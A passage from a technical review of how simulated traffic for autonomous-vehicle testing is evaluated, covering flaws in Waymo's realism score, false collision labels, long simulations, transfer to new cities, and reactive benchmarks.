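Cornelisse tested the realism score on traffic whose quality she already knew. She began with WOMD scenes in which no recorded road user collides or leaves the road. On these scenes, 32 exact copies of the recording scored 0.820, and a policy that drives at random scored 0.454, so the score's useful range is less than 0.4.

Cornelisse's numbers come from Emerge Lab's reimplementation, which has no traffic-light feature and ignores height. In January 2026 Emerge Lab corrected several errors in this code, including the order in which it averaged likelihoods. After the corrections, a self-play model scored about 0.67, below the 0.737 that Emerge Lab's documentation lists for its self-play baseline. Cornelisse's totals may therefore differ from Waymo's by several hundredths. Such a difference would not affect her main experiment, because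 its result follows almost entirely from the weights.

### One collision or many

In that experiment she marked collisions in the 32 copies without changing anyone's movements. Marking one collision in each copy lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Marking a collision at every time step of a single copy barely changed the score.

Collisions make up a quarter of the total weight, and the evaluation counts at most one per road user in each rollout. If all 32 rollouts contain a collision, the score loses the full 0.25. If only one does, the score loses about a thirty-second of that, or 0.008, no matter how many time steps in that rollout involve a collision.

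Cornelisse objects to counting a car that collides ten times the same as one that collides once, because the two are very different. But counting once makes sense for a crash rate, since two cars whose boxes overlap for three seconds have crashed once, not thirty times. Ignoring severity is a more serious omission, because a scrape at walking pace counts the same as a side impact at 70 km/h.

She also calls the weights arbitrary. Collisions and road departures together make up half the score, while the four motion features make up a fifth. In Emerge Lab's tests on clean scenes, copies of the recording averaged 0.606 on the motion features, so a simulator that got speeds, accelerations and turns completely wrong would score at most 0.12 lower. Colliding in half of its rollouts would lower its score by about as much.

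*Evaluating Traffic and Scenario Generation using Fidelity and Diversity Metrics*, a master's thesis (Fauth, 2025), shows that these weights can reward unrealistic driving. It compares seven traffic models on 200 validation scenes, with one rollout per scene. Halving the speed in the constant-velocity model, the crudest of the seven, raised the realism score from 0.371 to 0.466. A car travelling at 10 m/s slows to 5 m/s for no reason, but it hits fewer things and reaches fewer bends, where driving straight would take it off the road.

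The thesis also includes three versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), two of which differ mainly in the routes the cars follow. Cars that followed random routes along the lanes scored 0.669, and cars that followed their own recorded routes scored 0.632. When a car in the second group reached the end of its recorded route, it drove straight on, sometimes off the road.

Avoiding collisions isn't enough for a high score. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a fine-tuned SMART model scored 0.755, while agents trained by self-play with some human data scored 0.725 despite colliding less often. The score did reflect that agents trained by self-play without human data drive unlike people. They scored 0.68, with a likelihood of only 0.22 on the motion features.

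### Collisions that never happened

A simulator can match the recorded collision rate and still be unrealistic if the recorded collisions are false. Cornelisse counted collisions and off-road events in 5,000 randomly chosen WOMD training scenes, using only the road users that Waymo marks for prediction, whose tracks are less noisy than the rest. On average, 4.2 percent of the trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 percent an off-road event.

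She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors, and she must be right. Each trajectory lasts about nine seconds, so if 4.2 percent of them contained real collisions, a road user would crash every three or four minutes.

The off-road figure is harder to interpret because some of these events are errors in the tracks or the map, while others are probably accurate records of ordinary behaviour. Cornelisse doesn't say whether she left out pedestrians, who are off the road whenever they walk on the pavement. Drivers also cross the mapped road edge to enter car parks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, blame incomplete maps for some of these cases.

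Wang and colleagues also reviewed validation scenes by hand and found that in about 6 percent of them, noise in the recording made a vehicle appear to hit the road boundary. This is lower than Cornelisse's 16.3 percent, even though counting scenes, which each contain several trajectories, would tend to give a higher figure. The two counts use different definitions, and the hand review presumably excluded vehicles that really did leave the road.

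Stationary vehicles are a particular problem. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* excludes them from its own collision and off-road rates because their bounding boxes may be noisy or overlap from the start. Fauth found that parked cars at the roadside are labeled inconsistently, some as on the road and others as off it. Fauth also found that scenes with more pedestrians contain more recorded collisions.

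These errors also complicate comparisons between models. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their self-play agents with BehaviorGPT and VBD using a target of zero for both collisions and leaving the road, because they assumed that people almost never do either. That is reasonable for people, but the recordings don't show such low rates. Their collision rate is 4.2 percent, not far below the 5 to 6 percent for BehaviorGPT and VBD. Some of the two models' apparently bad driving may come from noise in the training data or the starting positions.

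### What one false label costs

Suppose a recording wrongly shows a car colliding, and a model never makes that car collide in its 32 rollouts. With the small pseudocount that fits the published scores, the likelihood of the recorded "collision" is

$$\frac{0+0.001}{32+2\times0.001}\approx0.00003$$

The effect on the scene's score depends on how the evaluation combines the likelihoods of its road users. Fauth's formula takes their ordinary average, while the supplement to *RLFTSim* uses the geometric mean. In a scene with five scored road users, one of which has a false label, the ordinary average is 0.8 and the geometric mean is about 0.13. The model would lose 0.05 of its realism score for the scene under the ordinary average and 0.22 under the geometric mean, which is almost as much as if all five had collided in every rollout.

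An example from Wang and colleagues supports the geometric mean. In one validation scene, noise in the recorded data placed a vehicle over the road boundary. A model trained only to imitate had an off-road rate of 6.7 percent, an off-road likelihood of 0.771 and a realism score of 0.700. After reinforcement learning, its off-road rate was 0.5 percent, but its off-road likelihood fell to 0.176 and its realism score to 0.550. The drop in off-road likelihood, times its weight of 0.25, accounts for the whole 0.15 loss in realism score. Every scene has at least two scored road users, so a single false label could hardly pull an arithmetic mean below 0.5.

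This gives entrants a reason to add collisions. Suppose that 4.2 percent of collision labels are false, that the errors are independent, and that each scene has five scored road users. A model that never collides would have an average collision likelihood of about

$$\left(0.958+0.042\times0.126\right)^5\approx0.83$$

where 0.126 is the fifth root of 0.00003. If the model instead made every scored road user collide in exactly one of the 32 rollouts, the average would be

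$$\left(0.958\times0.994+0.042\times0.500\right)^5\approx0.87$$

The pointless collisions would add about 0.01 to the realism score, ten times the gap between the three leading models. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because false collisions often come in pairs (two overlapping boxes produce two labels) and forced collisions would also disturb other features.

Fauth did something similar in Waymo's 2025 scenario generation contest by making every second pedestrian collide in scenes with more than four pedestrians. This raised the program's score on 430 validation scenes from 0.616 to 0.624. The program scored 0.6185 on the test set and came third of the four teams that published results, ahead of a learned model with 4.6 million parameters that scored 0.6030. It would probably have come third without the added collisions.

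Fauth proposes discarding scenes with recorded collisions, or removing the road users involved. Fauth also proposes classifying a vehicle as off-road if it stands still very close to the road edge, so that parked cars get consistent labels. Both changes would have to apply to the test scenes too, or the score would still favour copying the errors. Removing every recorded collision would also remove any real ones. Wang and colleagues reported that Waymo intended to revise the scoring in 2025, but the 2025 version kept the weight of 0.25 for road departures.

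### A flawless driver scores 0.72

Cornelisse combined these problems in one test on 5,000 randomly sampled training scenes. She copied the recordings exactly and set every collision and off-road indicator to zero. The result represents a driver who behaves exactly as people do but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

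Most of the loss must come from road departures, which have the same weight as collisions but are nearly four times as common in the recordings. The low score therefore has less to do with avoiding collisions than with kerbs, parked cars and perhaps pavements.

*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025), which presents a method for generating traffic without collisions, contrasts the 0.72 with 0.82 for a policy that reproduces the recorded collisions. But the 0.82 comes from Cornelisse's cleaned scenes, which contain no collisions. The contrast is probably about right anyway, because copies of the recordings score almost the same on clean scenes (0.832) as on ordinary ones (0.833), according to Emerge Lab's documentation.

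The logged oracle of 2023 also scored 0.722, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that a flawless driver reaches the practical upper limit. That oracle copied the recordings of the test scenes, including all their errors, and Waymo scored it with the 2023 weights and feature definitions. Applying the 2024 weights to its published feature scores would raise its total to about 0.805.

The 0.72 also doesn't show what a careful sim agent would score. Cornelisse changed the indicators without changing the positions, which no simulator can do. If a car's box crosses the road edge in its starting position, even a careful model begins off the road, and so matches the false label without making a mistake. Careful driving should therefore lower the score less than her test suggests.

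Wang and colleagues' results on a sample of validation scenes support this. They fine-tuned one model with three reinforcement learning methods and also tried a search that generates many rollouts and keeps the safest.

| Version | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road | minADE (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.724 | 12.4% | 15.3% | 1.32 |
| REINFORCE | 0.694 | 8.7% | 11.3% | 2.12 |
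| A2C | 0.703 | 7.5% | 10.7% | 2.01 |
| GRPO | 0.728 | 9.3% | 12.0% | 1.46 |
| Imitation plus search | 0.758 | 11.5% | 5.2% | not given |

REINFORCE and A2C made the traffic safer but lowered its realism score. The drop may reflect other changes rather than the added safety, since minADE also rose by more than half and the researchers found that the rollouts had become too similar. GRPO, which limits how far the model departs from its original behaviour, reduced collisions by a quarter and raised the score slightly. Search cut road departures by two thirds and raised the score by 0.034. A model that leaves the road too often can therefore still raise its score a lot by driving more carefully, and false labels matter more once it has few real errors left to remove.

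### Timing and bin edges

The evaluation pools the values from all time steps, so it ignores the order of events. Cornelisse objects that this hides important differences. For example, if a recording contains one false collision near the start, a policy that collides at every time step can score higher than one that never collides.

For testing an AV, the order of events matters most when one road user responds to another. Suppose the AV brakes and the driver behind brakes a second later. In a simulation, the same driver might brake just as hard and for just as long, but two seconds before the AV does. The driver's speeds and accelerations would have the same histograms in both cases. The gap between the cars and the time to collision would probably differ, because the simulated driver is no longer braking when the AV slows, but these two features have only a fifth of the score's weight.

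Their bins are also wide. According to Fauth's list of the settings, the distance to the nearest object has ten bins between −5 and 40 metres. If the bins are equal, each is 4.5 metres wide, and one runs from −0.5 to 4 metres. A car that passes 10 centimetres from a cyclist then falls into the same bin as one that passes 3.9 metres away. Acceleration has 11 bins between −12 and 12 m/s², so braking gently at 1.2 m/s² counts the same as braking firmly at 3.2 m/s².

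At the edge of a bin, by contrast, a tiny difference has a large effect. The bins for speed are 2.5 m/s wide. If a recorded car drives at a steady 9.9 m/s and the simulated car always drives at 10.1, they fall into different bins and the speed likelihood is close to zero. A simulated car at 7.6 m/s would get almost the maximum score because it shares a bin with the recorded car. Cornelisse found such jumps in the distance feature and suggests smoothing the histograms, though she isn't sure how much the jumps affect final scores. Real models spread their rollouts over several speeds, which reduces the effect.

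### One recorded future

*SPACeR* (2025) gives an example in which a recorded car turns into a car park while the simulated car continues straight along the road. The simulated car never crosses the kerb, but it gets a low score on the map features because the recorded car did something else.

In principle this is not a flaw. If one driver in ten turns into the car park, a model that sends one car in ten there scores lower in the scene where the driver turns and higher in the nine where the driver goes straight.

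This defence holds exactly for the ideal score, which averages the logarithms of the likelihoods over all scenes. The realism score averages the likelihoods themselves, and this changes which answer is best. Suppose each of $n$ scored road users independently does something with probability $r$, and the simulator gives it probability $q$. If the evaluation takes the geometric mean within a scene and the ordinary mean over scenes, the expected likelihood for this yes-or-no feature is

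$$\left[r\,q^{1/n}+(1-r)(1-q)^{1/n}\right]^n$$

For more than one road user, it is highest when

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

With five road users and a behaviour that 70 percent of people show, the best value of $q$ is about 74 percent. This distortion is small, but it is proportionally larger for rare behaviour. If 1 percent of people do something, a simulator gets the highest expected score when only 0.3 percent of its road users do it. The score therefore rewards understating rare behaviour. In addition, 32 rollouts are too few to show such low rates in any one scene.

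Fauth points out that even a perfect copy of a recording scores lower when the road user's speed varies more, so models can gain more points on simple drives than on complicated ones. Cornelisse suggests dividing each score by the score of a perfect copy. This would make totals easier to read, though a perfect simulator without access to the future would still score below 1.

### Realism and variety as separate numbers

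A single score can't show whether a model's traffic is implausible or merely repetitive, so Fauth borrowed two measures from image generation, fidelity and diversity. Fauth represents each trajectory as a point whose coordinates are based on the trajectory's lowest and highest values for each Waymo feature. Fidelity is higher when more simulated points lie close to real ones, and diversity is higher when more real points have simulated ones nearby. The table shows five of the seven models.

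| Model | Realism score | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.371 | 0.162 | 0.108 |
| Constant speed, halved | 0.466 | 0.286 | 0.088 |
| IDM on random routes | 0.669 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| SMART, training stopped early | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.706 |
| SMART | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.689 |

Halving the speed of the simplest traffic made it more plausible but slightly less varied, and its realism score rose without reflecting the loss of variety. IDM scored 0.037 below SMART for realism, but far below it on both other measures. Fauth used a very small SMART model and only one rollout per scene, so the gap between IDM and a leading model should be wider. In the last two rows, further training seems to have made SMART more accurate but less varied, although with 200 scenes the difference may be due to chance.

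These measures have the same weakness as the score, since they use the same features and recordings. A simulated car that crashes can count as realistic because its features are similar to those of a recorded car with a false collision label. Fauth found that the measures often didn't match how the traffic looked in whole generated scenes, and concluded that they weren't reliable enough for evaluating such scenes.

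### Should simulated drivers ever crash?

Cornelisse argues for removing collisions and road departures from the realism score. For normal driving, she would treat them as hard constraints and measure human-likeness separately. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* similarly uses the share of physically valid scenes as its main measure and the realism score as a supplement.

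Montali and colleagues had argued the opposite in 2023, when several entrants designed their models to avoid collisions. They wrote that distracted drivers exist and that a poor planner should sometimes collide with sim agents. Removing all collisions would cut off the tail of the distribution. If the simulated driver behind the AV always brakes in time, an AV that brakes suddenly for no reason looks safer than it is.

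The two sides partly have different uses in mind. Cornelisse says she is mainly concerned with driving policies, such as an AV's planner, and acknowledges that Waymo's benchmark is about matching a distribution. For a planner, her objections hold almost completely. An AV shouldn't reproduce human crashes, let alone false ones, and its planner shouldn't lose points for choosing a different safe route.

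In a ranking of sim agents by how well they imitate traffic, a flawless driver would deserve a low score if the recorded errors were real. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* prefers the realism score to the nuPlan benchmark's pass-or-fail safety checks because it also detects drivers who keep unnaturally large gaps. The false labels, the lost timing and the uneven bins are still problems for this use. Having only one recorded future per scene matters much less over tens of thousands of scenes.

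Montali and colleagues are right that testing an AV requires some simulated drivers to make mistakes, but the realism score can't show whether the drivers make the right ones. They acknowledge that WOMD has few examples of rare, dangerous driving and suggest adding more recorded collisions and near misses. As long as nearly all the recorded collisions are false, a simulator that matches their rate has mostly learned where bounding boxes overlap. It could get a perfect collision score with pedestrians who brush against each other and no drivers distracted by their phones.

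Cornelisse adds that developers need sim agents they can control and whose failures they can explain. This suggests a compromise: developers could start with careful drivers and add distracted ones deliberately, so they would know why a simulated driver hit the AV. They would still need other data to learn how often real drivers are distracted and how late they brake when they are.

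## Other measures, longer simulations and other cities

Before Waymo opened its benchmark in 2023, researchers had no common way to evaluate simulated traffic. Montali and colleagues compared 13 earlier evaluation protocols, sorted their measures into seven kinds and found little agreement. The table shows how many protocols used each kind, with an example of unrealistic traffic that would still score well on it.

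| Measure | Protocols (of 13) | Unrealistic traffic that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 10 | Cars that never move |
| Distance from the recorded path, such as minADE | 9 | Log replay, which never reacts |
| Off-road rate | 5 | Cars that never move |
| Reaching a destination | 5 | Cars that race there |
| Likelihood of each recording | 4 | Traffic that copies labelling errors |
| Match between whole datasets | 2 | The right speeds on the wrong roads |
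| Variety, or area covered | 2 | Random driving |

Researchers still use many of these measures alongside Waymo's realism score.

### Collisions, destinations and variety

Collision and off-road rates are easy to understand, but parked cars get perfect scores on both, and researchers count collisions differently. Ransiek and colleagues define the collision rate as the share of road users whose boxes overlap another's, while others use the share of scenes that contain a collision. If every scene has 20 road users and one scene in ten contains a collision between two of them, the rate is 10 percent of scenes but only 1 percent of road users. Some researchers also separate front, side and rear collisions, which helps show who hit whom.

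Checking whether road users reach their destinations would reveal the parked cars, but the recordings don't include destinations. Cornelisse and colleagues instead used each road user's last recorded position, which could be in the middle of a junction.

Reaching a destination also shows little about how human the driving is. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* converted recorded drives into its simulator's fixed set of movements. The converted drives reached the goal in 88.3 percent of cases, and the rest presumably missed it because rounding pushed them off course. Agents trained by self-play reached the goal in up to 94.3 percent of cases, but their realism score was at most 0.770, compared with 0.806 for the converted drives.

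To measure variety, researchers run the same scene several times and calculate how much of the map the road users cover, or how much the covered areas differ between runs. More variety isn't always better, because a model can cover more of the map by sending some cars across the pavement at a junction where everyone has to turn right.

### Distances between distributions

Researchers can also compare histograms of all the simulated and recorded values of some feature, such as speed. One common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

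$$\text{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here KL is the KL divergence introduced earlier. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount by which the values of one distribution must shift to produce the other.

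Suppose every recorded car drives at 10 m/s, while one simulator's cars all drive at 9 m/s and another's at 1 m/s. If the histogram bins are 0.5 m/s wide, neither simulator shares a bin with the recordings, so both have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 1. The Wasserstein distance is 1 m/s for the first simulator and 9 m/s for the second, so it reflects how far each is from the recordings.

Both measures can miss errors when they are computed over a whole pooled dataset. If recorded cars drive at 5 m/s past a school and at 15 m/s on an equally busy main road, a simulator that swaps the two speeds still has a distance of zero. Montali and colleagues found in their experiments that such pooled comparisons had limited sensitivity.

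Results on the nuPlan planning benchmark also show that a model with a smaller pooled distance can collide more often. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) compared seven traffic models by the Wasserstein distance between simulated and recorded accelerations and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The model with the fourth-smallest distance, 0.355, had the highest collision rate, 36.9 percent. GUMP, which ranked fifth with a distance of 0.472, had a collision rate of 23.8 percent.

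### Scoring a planner instead of the traffic

Developers can also test the AV more directly by putting a planner into the simulated traffic and scoring it. Two public tools for this are Waymax, which runs on WOMD, and nuPlan, which has its own 1,282 hours of recordings. According to Ransiek and colleagues, planning datasets such as nuPlan include where vehicles are going, which WOMD lacks. This makes it easier to check whether a planner reaches its destination. Waymax lets the tester choose between replayed, rule-based and learned traffic, and its measures include wrong-way driving and physically impossible steering or acceleration. A tester can also let a single road user react, for example to force a cut-in, while the rest follow their recorded paths. This makes the test easier to repeat but less realistic.

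The planner's result depends heavily on the traffic around it. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested the same rule-based planner in nuPlan scenes with traffic from two learned models, Nexus and AutoWorld. Its collision rate with other road users was 34.5 percent with Nexus and 10.5 percent with AutoWorld. No planner with either collision rate would be allowed on a road, so both models probably cause many false collisions. AutoWorld's rate may also be lower partly because its simulated drivers yield too readily.

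### What eight seconds hide

Most of these tests last eight or nine seconds, and Waymo's benchmark adds no new road users during that time. An AV driving at 10 m/s covers 80 metres in eight seconds, so most of the road users around it at the start are still nearby at the end. In a minute it covers 600 metres and reaches streets where the simulator has not placed any road users.

Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl (2025), in *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation*, ran two leading models, SMART and CAT-K, for 30 seconds. In one scene, most road users had left the area after 18 seconds, and the AV was driving on empty streets. On average, the number of road users was off by about 12 in both models, and the error kept growing. The researchers' own model, InfGen, had an average error of 8.1, which grew about half as fast.

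Running the usual score over a longer simulation would not have revealed this, because it measures only how cars move, not whether any are missing. When Yang and colleagues switched off arrivals and departures in all three models and scored 30 seconds of movement, InfGen and SMART both got 0.743 and CAT-K got 0.732.

InfGen handles arrivals and departures with extra tokens. After each half-second of movement, it picks "keep" or "remove" for every road user. Then it picks "add", followed by a position and heading for a new road user, and repeats this until it picks a token that starts the next half-second. It can learn this from nine-second recordings, because road users come and go in those too. WOMD's maps are a harder limit, because they cover only the area around each recorded drive, and the AV often drove off the edge of the map even within 30 seconds.

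### Simulating a whole trip

In *SceneDiffuser++*, Tan, Lambert and colleagues (2025) aimed to simulate entire trips across a city. They obtained larger maps from WOMD's creators, covering everything within a kilometre of each recorded drive. They started from Waymo's earlier diffusion model, SceneDiffuser, which fails in the opposite way to SMART. In their long runs, every agent present at the start had to stay within range of the AV, and the model kept them there by bringing the traffic to a standstill.

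SceneDiffuser++ has 128 slots, each of which can hold one road user at a time. For every slot and time step, it generates a position, heading, size and type, plus a validity value for whether the road user is present and visible. A road user enters when this value rises, and has left or become hidden behind something when it falls. The slot can then hold another road user, so the number of slots doesn't limit how many the AV can meet during a trip. The model generates traffic lights in the same way.

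An absent road user has no position, so Tan and colleagues fill the missing values with zeros and, where a user is absent, train the model only to predict the absence. During generation, they multiply the other values by the predicted validity at every noise-removal step. If a car is 30 percent likely to be present, its coordinates shrink to 30 percent of their size. This keeps cars whose presence is still uncertain from drifting to implausible positions. Rounding the validity to yes or no instead raised the divergence for the number of arrivals from 0.21 to 0.48. Without the multiplication, the collision divergence was 0.67 instead of 0.42.

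For the main test, Tan and colleagues simulated 60 seconds of traffic, split the результат into windows as long as the recordings, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each window. The table gives the average divergence for three traffic models when SceneDiffuser++ drives the AV, where lower values are better.

| Feature | IDM | SceneDiffuser | SceneDiffuser++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users present | 0.397 | 0.537 | 0.305 |
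| Arrivals | 0.626 | 0.692 | 0.212 |
| Departures | 0.517 | 0.572 | 0.209 |
| Average speed | 0.284 | 0.456 | 0.306 |
| Off-road rate | 0.206 | 0.238 | 0.160 |
| Collision rate | 0.299 | 0.381 | 0.419 |

The large gains are in arrivals and departures, where the other two models could hardly score well because they can't add agents. SceneDiffuser++ did worst on collisions, whichever model drove the AV. Tan and colleagues explain that new cars can appear in the AV's path because the traffic model plans four seconds ahead without information about where the AV will go. Matching the recorded collision rate is a doubtful goal, though, since most recorded collisions are labelling errors.

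A simulated driver who updates only every four seconds could hit a braking AV, as the replayed car in the opening example did after four seconds. When Tan and colleagues had both models update every second, the collision divergence fell from 0.419 to 0.312, but the number of road users present became less realistic, with a divergence of 0.346. The model places newcomers better when it can plan their arrival further ahead.

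Longer trips are even harder to simulate. When the run length increased from 30 to 300 seconds, the divergence rose from 0.253 to 0.402 for the number of road users and from 0.117 to 0.208 for the off-road rate, but hardly changed for collisions. Each figure is an average over the whole run, so the final minute of a five-minute trip is probably worse than the average.

### SUMO and learned traffic over a minute

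A rule-based simulator has no training data to drift away from, so its simulations might degrade less over time. Liang (2025) tested this in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, using SUMO, a long-established traffic engineering simulator. Liang wrote software that converts WOMD scenes into SUMO's format and used it to run the whole dataset in SUMO.

In eight-second simulations, SUMO scored 0.653 for realism under the 2024 rules, compared with 0.751 for SMART. That is still a respectable score for a simulator with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters. SUMO's minADE was 5.8 metres against SMART's 1.5, probably in part because Liang's software has to estimate where each car is going. In the 60-second simulations, Liang measured only collisions and road departures.

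| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.47% | 0.73% |
| SMART | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 25.07% | 15.26% |

Liang concludes that SUMO is more stable over long runs than representative learned simulators. The table supports this for TrafficBots, an older learned model. In one example, a TrafficBots car left the road after 30 seconds and was still wandering off-road 20 seconds later. The comparison with SMART is mixed, since SMART's cars left the road more often than SUMO's but collided slightly less. Still, in one scene, SMART's left-turning cars pulled out in front of oncoming traffic after about 50 seconds and caused several collisions.

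Liang also added rules to SUMO that keep certain vehicles stationary, including parked cars, vehicles far from any lane, and cars already waiting at a red light. The traffic signals keep their last state from the first second of the recording. If they also did so in the 60-second runs, a car waiting at a red light would have stayed there for the whole minute, with no risk of leaving the road.

Liang's rates are hard to compare with those in other papers. Cornelisse found labelled collisions in 4.2 percent of recorded nine-second trajectories. Liang's rate is only 0.35 percent over a full minute, which suggests that Liang counts something other than trajectories, perhaps time steps. Neither rate measures whether streets empty, as Yang and colleagues found they did in 30-second simulations with SMART.

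### Finding something to compare a long simulation with

After 30 seconds, few simulated road users have a counterpart in the recording, so researchers cannot score them one by one. Yang and Tan and their colleagues therefore used pooled distributions, but these can again match when the simulation has the right speeds on the wrong roads. In *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026) propose comparing each short stretch of simulation with the recordings most similar to it. A neural network summarises the stretch as a list of numbers, and a search finds the recordings with the closest summaries. The method therefore compares fast traffic on a wide road with recordings of fast traffic on wide roads.

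To check the method, Xiao and colleagues generated 63 variants of traffic from SMART and CAT-K and scored them over eight seconds, the duration for which the standard realism score is available. Their method's scores correlated with the standard score at 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the pooled method. On speeds and accelerations, the pooled method's correlation was negative, so it tended to give better scores to the variants that the standard score ranked lower.

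This check inherits the faults of the standard score, and it covers only the first eight seconds. The search could also excuse some errors. If all the traffic on a main road froze, as in SceneDiffuser's long runs, the closest recordings would probably be of traffic jams, and the frozen cars would match them well. Xiao and colleagues partly guard against this by also scoring the numbers of arrivals and departures, which they call traffic flow. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. These are their results for 30-second simulations:

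| Model | Adds road users | Behaviour | Traffic flow | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | No | 0.760 | 0.718 | 0.738 |
| CAT-K | No | 0.758 | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| InfGen | Yes | 0.697 | 0.764 | 0.729 |
| RosettaSim | Yes | 0.741 | 0.785 | 0.762 |

The models that add no new agents have the best behaviour scores. Xiao and colleagues say this is because these models produce thinner traffic, with fewer chances to collide. SMART also has a higher combined score than InfGen, but InfGen led by 0.661 to 0.652 in Yang and colleagues' own evaluation, so the ranking over 30 seconds depends on whose evaluation is used.

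RosettaSim, Xiao and colleagues' own model, is built around a small language model pre-trained on text. They noticed that a few motion tokens are very common and many are rare, as with words. Pre-training on text seems to help only slightly. On a small validation sample, adding the language model raised SMART's eight-second score from 0.7631 to 0.7658, and they attribute 63 percent of that gain to the network's design rather than its pre-training.

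### Moving to another city

All four of these long-horizon studies tested only on WOMD, which was recorded in six US cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* used nuPlan to test how a driving model performs in a city it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained an imitation model on 3,200 scenes from Boston, then had it control all the moving vehicles in simulated scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left.

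In Singapore, the Boston-trained model reached its goal in 42.3 percent of cases, compared with 55.5 percent for the same kind of model trained locally. Even the local model failed in almost half of all cases, so many of the failures are due to the model itself, which had little training data, rather than to the change of city. The Boston-trained model left the road in 36 percent of cases but collided in only 3.9 percent. In one test in Boston, a Singapore-trained car kept to the left and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on after 3.6 seconds.

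The realism score changed much less than the driving did. In Singapore, the Boston model scored 0.680 and the local model 0.701, while random driving scores 0.407. A gap of 0.02 would be very large at the top of Waymo's leaderboard, but it barely reflects how often the cars went off the road.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* also offers a remedy, which is to train the Boston model by self-play on maps of Singapore, with typical speed limits and traffic densities but no recordings of local drivers. The best versions reached their goals in 87 to 94 percent of cases and scored between 0.757 and 0.770 for realism. Self-play on Boston's roads helped much less, so the layout of the streets must account for a good part of the difference between the cities. Adding 3,200 scenes of human driving from Singapore improved the results only modestly further.

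This is encouraging for someone building sim agents, as far as road layout goes. A map can't show how closely a city's drivers follow each other or whether they let others merge, and the researchers acknowledge that local driving culture is hard to capture this way. The move from Boston to Singapore is also unusually difficult, so a model trained on WOMD would presumably lose less performance in another US city, but this experiment can't show how much less.

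### Adding lidar to the boxes

WOMD's format also leaves out many things that block a driver's view, such as a wall at a junction. AutoWorld keeps the boxes and the map but adds lidar, which records obstructions such as walls and vans, though it is no better than a camera at detecting a pedestrian behind them. It divides the space around the AV into small cubes, and one network learns to predict which cubes will be occupied over the next few seconds. A diffusion model then uses these predictions to generate every agent's movements.

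The abstract of *AutoWorld* reports a 36 percent reduction in collision rates. This figure comes from nuPlan rather than WOMD, and it appears to mean percentage points. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues sorted nuPlan scenes by how often road users were hidden from the AV. In the most heavily obscured third, AutoWorld had a collision rate of 14.6 percent, about 36 points below Nexus. That implies a rate of about 51 percent for Nexus and a relative reduction of about 70 percent.

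Lidar's contribution to this is less clear. In the same scenes, the researchers' own simpler diffusion model had a collision rate of 58.0 percent without lidar and 42.7 percent with it. The rest of the drop, to 14.6 percent, came from predicting future occupancy and from AutoWorld's other features. One of these is a sampling method that favours futures without collisions or road departures, which would lower the rate regardless of lidar. The sampling method probably isn't the main cause, though. In a different nuPlan test, in which one car tried to hit the AV, switching the method off raised the rate of other collisions from 7.0 to 9.4 percent, still far below the 23.7 percent for Nexus.

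AutoWorld's advantage almost disappears on WOMD. Its realism score is 0.7865, compared with 0.7852 for TrajTok, the best competing model trained purely by imitation, and 0.7864 for the best one fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that the nuPlan comparison omits the models based on SMART, which dominate Waymo's leaderboard, so AutoWorld was compared with weaker models on nuPlan. WOMD also supplies lidar only for the first second of each test scene.

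AutoWorld uses the lidar data in WOMD. Removing its occupancy predictions lowered its score on a set of validation scenes from 0.775 to 0.747, but even with them it only matches models that use no lidar. These results do not show whether lidar would also improve the SMART family, or whether those models already get the same information some other way.

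## How simulated road users react when the tested car departs from the recording

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), an entrant's model usually controls both the autonomous vehicle (AV) and the road users around it. In a safety test, the developer's own software drives the AV, and the model has to respond to it. A high realism score therefore doesn't show how the simulated driver behind will react if the AV brakes where the recorded car kept going. Montali and colleagues recognised this limitation in 2023 and wrote that it would be valuable to test entries against AV software that the entrants don't control.

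Simulating traffic is easier when the model also controls the AV. If the model makes the AV brake at a clear junction in only about 2 percent of rollouts, the score hardly reflects how well the simulated driver behind responds. New AV software might brake there every time. Models that generate several seconds of motion for all road users together have a further advantage, because they can coordinate the AV's braking with the follower's response.

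### Sending the AV down a different path

*ReactSim-Bench*, from June 2026, takes the AV away from the traffic model and moves it along a fixed path that differs from the recorded one. Its 2,636 test scenes come from the nuPlan dataset. Each path had to be physically possible and had to force another vehicle to react, but a reasonable driver also had to be able to avoid the conflict. Drawing thousands of such paths by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers generated candidates and selected from them:

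1. They picked out scenes with possible conflicts, based on how many vehicles were near the AV, how close they were and their time to collision (TTC).
2. They ran Diffusion Planner, a published planner that generates paths from random noise, 16 times in each scene. They removed its route information and increased its randomness so that it would try different manoeuvres.
3. They used rules to discard paths that stayed close to the recording, left the road, required impossible movements, affected nobody or ran into a stationary or slow vehicle.
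4. They checked the remaining paths by eye and kept at most one per scene.

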